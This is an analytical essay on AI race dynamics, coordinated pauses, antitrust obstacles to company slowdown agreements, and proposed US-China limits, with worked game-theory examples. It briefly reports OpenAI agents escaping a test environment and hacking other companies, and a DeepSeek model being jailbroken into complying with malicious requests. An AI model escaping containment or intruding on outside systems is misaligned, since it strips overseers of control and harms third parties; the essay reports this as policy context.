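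Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ, and both sides know it. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to try to win. If e is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.6 the risk is 25%, and with a lead of 0.8 or more it is zero.

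Risk in this race is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that the better performer doesn't always win. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when a small advantage greatly raises the chance of winning. In their main illustration, public knowledge becomes riskier at about the point where an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because rivals that are far apart learn this and compete less.

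Their historical examples include the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model, but a few selected cases can't show how often secrecy has this effect.

Both countries would learn from inspections under an AI agreement how close they were to each other. That would help while the agreement lasted. But if it collapsed when the two were nearly level, they would start racing knowing they were close, which is what makes cutting corners most tempting.

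*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a hostile follower may be most dangerous when it is slightly behind. In the paper's model, a distant follower gives up, while a capable one close behind gambles on a risky technology because it has little other chance of winning. If enmity is high, the danger can fall when the follower catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a narrower gap always means more risk. The 2022 result is a reason to worry about a freeze that keeps a hostile follower just behind.

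In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the lead with the perceived cost of losing control of AI. When the two countries are nearly level, both race unless they think that cost is very high. When the gap is larger, a cautious leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar behavior with human players. Their unsafe choices depended partly on their attitude to risk, but also on what the opponent did and on fear of falling behind. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that would hit both sides.

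Agreeing to stop is also difficult. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news eventually helps, but at some levels of trust it first makes matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In Gan's model, countries decide at the same moment, which avoids this waiting, but they may still race even when cooperation would leave them better off. Inspectors may therefore need to prove quickly that a country has stopped, as well as catch it if it starts again.

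### What researchers could measure

Researchers can use tests of released models to estimate how far behind the follower is, but not how quickly it would catch up with a leader that had stopped. To estimate that, they also need to know how much of the follower's progress comes from the diffusion of the leader's work. They could estimate this by comparing the follower's progress before and after the leader blocks copying or stops publishing its methods.

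A short pause by the leader would be even more informative. If the catch-up time is 12 months, the simple formula predicts that the follower's speed will fall by about half within three months if diffusion supplies 94% of its progress, but by only a fifth if diffusion supplies 58%. Three months of test scores would be noisy, but researchers might still detect a difference this large.

| Assumption | Baseline value | Data that could replace it |
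|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the pace | The same research projects run with different amounts of compute |
| Growth of compute during a pause | Doubles every six months | Chip sales and data center declarations |
| Rate of finding secret programs | 0.03 to 0.06 a month | Trial inspections in which a test team hides training runs |
| Time needed to restart | None | Restart drills at data centers |
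| Cost of monitoring | 27 times the rate of findings | Budgets of pilot inspections and reviews of what inspectors learned |

Two companies or friendly governments could run the trial inspections before any treaty existed. If inspectors found one hidden run in every 20 months of searching, the detection rate would be 0.05 per month, close to the most that the countries in the baseline will pay for.

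The value of a temporary lead is much harder to measure. Exercises could test what a country could do with AI a few months ahead of its rival's, such as breaking into protected networks or designing weapons. They would not show how much a government cares about those advantages, and a government bargaining over a pause has reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

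## Agreements among AI companies and competition law

The leading AI company has much the same reason to refuse a limit as the leading country does. If it stops improving its models, its customers can switch to a rival, its researchers can leave for a company that is still building, and its investors, who paid for fast growth, can sell their shares. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on the AI boom.

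The leader could also lose influence over its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals copy a company's safety practices when job candidates say those practices are why they chose that company. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company.

Rival companies, unlike rival countries, have courts that enforce contracts, but a contract in which competitors promise to produce less is normally illegal.

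### What American law forbids

When competitors agree to produce less, their customers pay more, as they do when OPEC cuts output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and output limits among competitors, as illegal "per se", without this weighing. OPEC's members can agree on cuts because they are governments, and American courts have declined to hear antitrust cases against the group.

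Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output and declare it illegal per se. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more flexible. In 1984 it judged a limit on televised college football under the rule of reason because teams can't compete without some joint rules, though it still struck the limit down. AI companies would find this exception hard to use because each can build and sell models without the others.

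The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. A professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act already rests on the judgment that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a company that loses such a case pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause that a court would probably uphold.

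Federal officials have offered little guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that AI companies stop only when a test gives them a reason to. Their scheme has five steps:

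1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
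4. The first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the original test.

The paper does not define failing or specify how similar a model must be, though both would determine who has to stop. It describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a developer pause. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis.

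| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each decides alone |
| Agreement | A contract among the developers, with penalties | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Lower, but still serious |
| Legal requirement | A regulator with the power to fine | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor offers the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, but they eventually want a legal requirement. They hope that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but say they aren't experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still take another company's product off the market.

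Inspections and penalties help make a private slowdown agreement work by reassuring the leader that its rivals have stopped, but they also increase the legal risk, because they help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A law requiring the slowdown avoids this problem, since companies that obey it aren't conspiring.

### Who pays for a rival's failed test

Suppose companies A, B and C earn monthly profits of $30 million, $20 million and $10 million from their best models. A's model fails a test. B's model is similar, so A and B both withdraw their models for three months. C's model is weaker and stays on sale. A loses $90 million and B loses $60 million, while C loses nothing and may gain some of their customers.

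If B's model is as dangerous as A's, B has only stopped a little earlier than it should have anyway. If B's model is safe, B has lost money because of A's problem, and none of the five steps compensates it. Making A pay compensation would raise its cost of failing from $90 million to $150 million and give it more reason to choose easy tests. The three companies could instead share the $150 million in proportion to their normal profits, with A bearing $75 million, B $50 million and C $25 million. That seems fairer, but a court would probably be even more suspicious of competitors who paid each other to keep products off the market. Competition law can therefore block the side payments as well as the pause.

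The leader is probably the most exposed, because the most capable model is likely to reach a danger threshold first. Alaga and Schuett also expect the other developers to want to restart before the one whose model failed. If they did, the leader would be idle while its followers caught up.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might raise a false alarm to delay its competitors. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that a false alarm would need the help of several teams inside the company.

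### From pledges to a lawsuit

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In June it offered to slow down if others verifiably did too, arguing that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front. It said a joint pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A conditional offer protects the leader from having to stop alone, but if a competitor accepts it, the two companies may have an agreement under the Sherman Act.

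On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

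The signers wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design a system voluntarily before the government stepped in.

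On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This was the second of three steps, after outside evaluators and before international coordination. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. They committed to very little. Hassabis said the details still needed work. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release.

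Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman replied two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that these talks seemed to be about safety work rather than a general slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both be right about the waiver, because sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend under the rule of reason than agreeing on how fast to improve them.

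A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give AI companies limited protection when they share information about certain dangers, such as loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats. It wouldn't cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs present Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, so even asking for permission can be used against companies in court.

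The complaint doesn't allege that the companies invented the danger, and their motives wouldn't matter under the per se rule. Its weakness is that the executives' statements set no common speed, date or penalty. The plaintiffs will also have trouble showing that they got worse products, because AI has kept improving quickly.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but said guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plans. Such a letter would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in California.

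### Which limits are in force?

No agreement among the companies currently limits how fast they improve their models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 is voluntary and calls for outside evaluators. On December 3 the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Some evaluators have already started work. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, which would help verify a joint limit but doesn't create one.

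The US government did delay some releases earlier in the year. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of a model. These orders restricted access to finished models, but the companies could keep training new ones.

The clearest limit on pace is one Anthropic has set for itself. On November 30, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

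The 14-day wait probably delays research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 30% faster, and developing the next one with its help would take 90 days. During the wait, researchers do 14 days of work that they could have done in about 11 with the new model, so developing the next one takes about 93 days instead of 90. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days. The wait therefore matters more as AI takes over more of the research, and Amodei says the wait could get longer.

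The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice because it equals nearly half of the three-month lag that Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's American rivals may be even closer. But Anthropic can drop either limit at any time, as it dropped its earlier commitments.

Amodei now wants Congress to pass speed limits that would bind every frontier developer. This would solve the antitrust problem, and Anthropic would not have to slow down alone. He considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

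### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the leading companies are asking for limits because they would benefit from them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

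Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company can adopt a costly rule and then ask the government to impose it on everyone, which hurts rivals that are less able to afford it. The economist Bruce Yandle called a related pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who made money from them. The article claims that Anthropic is playing both parts.

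Outside evaluation could well have this effect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $1 billion. A small company would presumably need less evaluation, but some of the cost would be the same at any size.

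The magazine also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from an organization whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. A direct payment like Accenture's is a more obvious conflict of interest.

One reply is that the rules need not apply to small companies. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, for example, covers only the most advanced models. Another reply is that Anthropic accepted a six-week delay before its rivals had to. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was just a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry. The delay partly meets that challenge but doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company might accept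 a short delay to win a law that helps it for years.

Whatever the motive for a limit, its design determines who benefits. Suppose the leader's models are at 100 on an ability scale, a follower's are at 80, and both improve by 10 a year. If a law limits everyone to 5 a year, the follower stays 20 behind and needs four years instead of two to reach the leader's present level. If that limit applies only above 100, the follower still reaches 100 in two years. By then the leader is at 110, so its lead has shrunk from 20 to 10. The second rule is harder to criticize as protecting the leader, but it also gives the leader more reason to oppose it.

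## Proposed limits between the United States and China, and who would pay

A law that slows American AI companies leaves Chinese ones free to catch up, so plans for a lasting slowdown usually end with an agreement between the two countries. The United States would give up more than China under most limits, but the proposals differ in how much it would give up and what it could get back if the agreement collapsed.

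| Proposal | What the United States gives up | What it gets | If the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing | Fewer attacks that could hurt anyone | Its position is unchanged |
| Testing before release | Some time, some secrecy | Safer Chinese models | It releases models at its old pace |
| Speed limit on self-improving AI | The chance that its lead compounds | Time for safety research | A rival that cheated may be ahead |
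| Full pause | Progress, and possibly its lead | The most time | It must restart quickly |
| Plan A | Research secrets, secure sites for new data centers | A long joint slowdown | China keeps what it learned but can lose its new data centers |
| Lead first, talks later | Chip sales to China | A bigger lead to bargain with | The race continues |

### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei ranked the first four by difficulty in the September essay that called for a slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would come next. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder, and a substantial limit on all AI progress, or even a pause, would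 be hardest. Amodei called that last level "unlikely" and admitted that giving a standards body "real teeth" wouldn't be easy, as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports.

The ranking roughly follows the size of the leader penalty. Neither government gains if terrorists can use AI to make a virus, so a ban on helping them sets the leader back no more than the follower. The harder levels set the leader back more because they take away progress, and the leader has more of it to lose.

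Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Suppose the leader's AI scores 100 on some scale of ability and the follower's scores 80. Each improvement helps produce the next, so both scores grow by 10% a month until a speed limit holds them to 5%.

| After 12 months | Leader | Follower | Gap | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
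|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow 10% a month | 314 | 251 | 63 | 2.3 months |
| Both grow 5% a month | 180 | 144 | 36 | 4.6 months |
| Leader 5%, follower 10% | 180 | 251 | −71 | Already ahead |

If both countries obey, the limit cuts the leader's surplus by almost half but leaves the ratio unchanged and doubles the leader's lead in time. Amodei's claim is therefore sound if the leader mostly needs time, for example to fix software before a rival can attack it. The claim is weaker if power depends on the size of the surplus.

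The limit also has to apply to the follower. A rule that covers only AI capable of building its own successors might not apply to a follower whose AI can't yet do this. If such a follower grew by 7% a month while the leader kept to 5%, it would catch up in about a year without breaking the rule.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. A country with missile submarines can deter an enemy that has many more warheads, but nobody has shown that a fixed amount of AI would similarly protect a country against a rival with much better AI.

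### Waiting periods between models

The simplest speed limit is a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research. Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter post, *AI*, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model speeds up research by 10% | By 30% | By 100% |
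|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 21 days | 45 days |

A follower's newest model is weaker than the leader's and probably speeds up research less, so the same wait delays the follower less. If the leader's new model speeds up research by 30% and the follower's by 10%, a 90-day wait shrinks the lead by about 13 days with each new model. At that rate, the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December would last about seven generations of models. It would last only four or five if the rule applied to American companies alone and Chinese companies kept their present pace.

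Delaying public release would also delay followers that copy a stronger model by training on its answers. The leader would lose sales during the wait but could still use the model for its own research, so its real lead may grow. China would have good reason to ask that any waiting period cover internal use as well.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation in the form of a scenario. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. They track AI chips, share research and later pause. Data centers keep growing in the meantime, but the governments slow the search for better algorithms.

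Making the best methods public is almost the opposite of capping compute. Inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips, but once everyone has the best methods, a secret project has to compete using the same methods as its rivals and far fewer chips.

The plan estimates that secret projects might have about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, that would be 100,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. But a country with half the world's compute would have a hundred times as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a secret project using all of that 0.5% would move at a tenth of that country's full speed.

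If compute stayed constant, a rival working secretly for five years during a pause would achieve what the leader could do in six months. After discovering the project and restarting, the leader would need a little under seven months to catch up. The rival could do serious harm in that time, but it wouldn't necessarily keep its lead.

The authors also put the chance that the agreement breaks down within ten years at about 50%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7% a year, and the agreement has a 71% chance of lasting five years. A leader considering Plan A therefore has to care a great deal about its position after a breakdown.

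For this reason, Plan A would put new data centers where the rival could force their destruction. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 10, and each builds 200 more under the agreement. If the agreement collapses and all the chips survive, the United States has 300 units and China has 210. If each side destroys the other's new data centers, they return to 100 and 10. China would lose 95% of its compute, which gives it a strong reason to comply, and the United States would regain its 10-to-1 advantage. The threat has to be believable, though, and a government might hesitate until it was too late if carrying out the threat required a military strike.

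### Why Plan A would be hard to accept in Washington

Plan A would appeal to China in large part because it includes shared research, which is probably the part the US government would like least. A government can destroy chips when a deal ends, but foreign researchers will still know the training methods they learned. Under the November 2025 draft treaty, the United States would also lose its lead, but it wouldn't have to publish the methods behind that lead.

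The best reply is that the United States could use its compute to get ahead again. Suppose sharing research has erased a six-month lead by the time the agreement ends, and neither side can copy the other afterward. The United States would rebuild that lead in about nine months if it had ten times as much compute as China, or about 20 months if it had only twice as much. Sharing research is much less risky for the leader if the agreement lets it keep its advantage in chips.

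Plan A also lacks procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to agree on when to start the pause, whether a suspicious cluster was a breach and when AI was safe enough to continue. With one vote each, they could easily deadlock. If both must agree to end the pause, the country that benefits from delay can block a restart, but if both must keep renewing it, either country can end it alone. Baruch's plan raised a similar dispute in 1946, over whether great powers could veto punishments. An agreed end date or safety test would leave fewer decisions to argue about, although someone would still have to run the test.

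Public research also creates the risk that someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Tracking large data centers would then achieve very little. Plan A tries to slow such discoveries but doesn't stop researchers from sharing them. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the research was safe. It also wouldn't solve the problem between the two governments, because if both had the algorithm, each could run it in secret.

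### If one breach could win everything

The most serious objection, which applies to any pause, is that a country that cheats successfully could gain lasting control over everyone else. Nobody could then punish it, so even a few percent chance of cheating may be too much for its rival to accept.

But a breach also exposes the cheater to the danger the pause was meant to avoid. Suppose sole control is worth 100 to a country and shared control is worth 50. If both countries comply, a 10% chance of disaster remains, so complying is worth 45. A country that cheats gets sole control if nobody notices and has to race for an equal share if somebody does, but in either case it may lose control of its AI and get nothing.

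| Chance that nobody notices the breach in time | Cheating doesn't pay if the risk of losing control is above |
|---|---|
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 55% |

Even when a breach is certain to beat the rival, a selfish government should keep the agreement if it thinks the chance of losing control is modestly above 50%. That threshold depends heavily on the value of sole control. If sole control is worth 1,000 and a share is still worth 50, an undetected breach is a bad bet only if the risk is above 95%.

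The two governments' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as inspections do. A government has little reason to start a secret program to build superintelligence if it doubts that superintelligence is possible, and a strong reason not to if it thinks superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The dangerous rival is one that expects superintelligence to be decisive and thinks its own scientists can control it.

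This argument supports a joint pause much better than a unilateral one. A leader that stops alone gives up its lead and may still suffer the disaster if a rival causes it. The blogger josefely argues against a unilateral slowdown in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) and goes through ways for each country to verify that the other has slowed down.

Amodei made a similar argument in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. At Davos the same month, he said his side couldn't slow down because rivals were building AI "at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

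By September, Amodei wanted the United States to try negotiating limits with China. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. These events made racing look more dangerous, which is enough to change the decision in the example above, even though they didn't make China easier to negotiate with.

### Building a bigger lead before negotiating

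Amodei still wants the United States to negotiate with a larger lead. In his September essay, he calls for keeping democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them breathing room. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He held this view before he called for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June essay as favoring an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies.

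A country with a lead can use that time to work on safety. If China kept advancing at America's present speed, a four-month lead would let the United States delay its own progress by at most four months before China caught up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. By this simple arithmetic, the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to delay that long on its own, and Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure such a lead.

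Export controls can also slow the follower. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the square-root rule, China's own research would move at 30% of America's full speed. If copying also stopped, the United States could slow to about a third of its full speed without China catching up. With only twice China's compute, it could slow only to about 71%.

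Anthropic also argues for a large lead on the grounds that close competition pressures companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate them. It also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to want testing standards in both countries, but weaker evidence that a bigger American lead would improve Chinese practices.

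The strategy leaves little time for talks with China, and even less for building up inspections, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and the lead it describes would take until about then to build. A leader may also become less willing to agree to limits as its lead grows. The United States turned down a ban on MIRVs while it was comfortably ahead and couldn't get one on good terms later. Under an equal ceiling, a leader 24 months ahead would give up far more than one four months ahead, so the strategy makes some of the agreements it is supposed to enable harder for the leader to accept.

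In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI models would decide everything, because a country's power also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and many other things. If AI did become strong enough to outweigh all of them, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

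*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, supports Amodei on this point and backs the three export-control bills he wants, including the Chip Security Act. It argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. That is probably right for short delays. But slowing down for safety uses up the lead unless China slows too, so a country can't count on the same lead for both extra time and a lasting strategic advantage.

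### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump wants the United States to keep its lead in AI without slowing down. On September 14 he said efforts to make his administration slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, this means China could offer the United States almost nothing that would make up for not winning.

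American policy has been less absolute. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200. By mid-September his administration had also held off on harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models. A government that thought a lead in AI was decisive would probably not sell chips to its rival unless it expected the sales to keep that rival dependent.

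During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a first joint step with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in November. The hotline doesn't slow AI progress in either country, and it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

Public opinion gives American leaders some room to go further. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. People who want a slowdown may still oppose giving China research or chips to get one.

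China's government says it favors cooperation but objects to the terms. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI and called distillation a common practice. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and carried criticism of the proposed curbs as hostile and groundless. Sputnik repeated that criticism in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

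Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI and has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source models. This position suits a follower, because open models spread Chinese technology and a global framework could weaken American controls. None of the Chinese responses to Amodei that KNBA reports offered to limit China's development. But Beijing has a fair complaint, because Amodei used his essay to ask China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to cut off China's access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wondered what such cooperation would look like.

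Chinese developers' clearest complaints are about compute. According to Anthropic, executives at leading companies have said they fear falling further behind because they can't get enough chips, and one called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic uses these remarks to argue for tighter controls, so it had reason to choose the strongest ones. It also notes that a growing number of researchers in Chinese companies worry about AI safety, and that some companies now keep their best models private. Those companies would lose less from a ban on releasing open weights.

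Other countries may have to accept whatever limits the United States and China agree on. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the limits for everyone. China and France made a similar complaint about the 1963 nuclear test ban.

### Chips and rare earths as payment

The United States and China already exchange restraint for other benefits. In 2025 Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles, drones and many other products, and Washington reduced tariffs in return. American data centers also depend on Chinese components, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV. China therefore has something to offer the United States for giving up part of its lead. A supply guarantee works somewhat like the annual delivery of sealskins, because each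 side can stop if the other does. But the United States would be in a weak position if the deliveries stopped after it had lost its lead.

China would most obviously want chips in return for accepting inspections and limits, but selling them would be dangerous for the United States. If sales reduced the American advantage in compute from 10:1 to 2:1, China's research would go more than twice as fast under the square-root rule, and the United States would have much less time to respond to a breach.

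Plan A's data centers suggest a way around this. The United States could let China use more American chips if they were kept where the United States could destroy them or switch them off, so China would have the compute only while it kept the agreement. China might not value this offer much, since it has avoided buying even the H200s it was allowed to have so that its own chip industry can grow.
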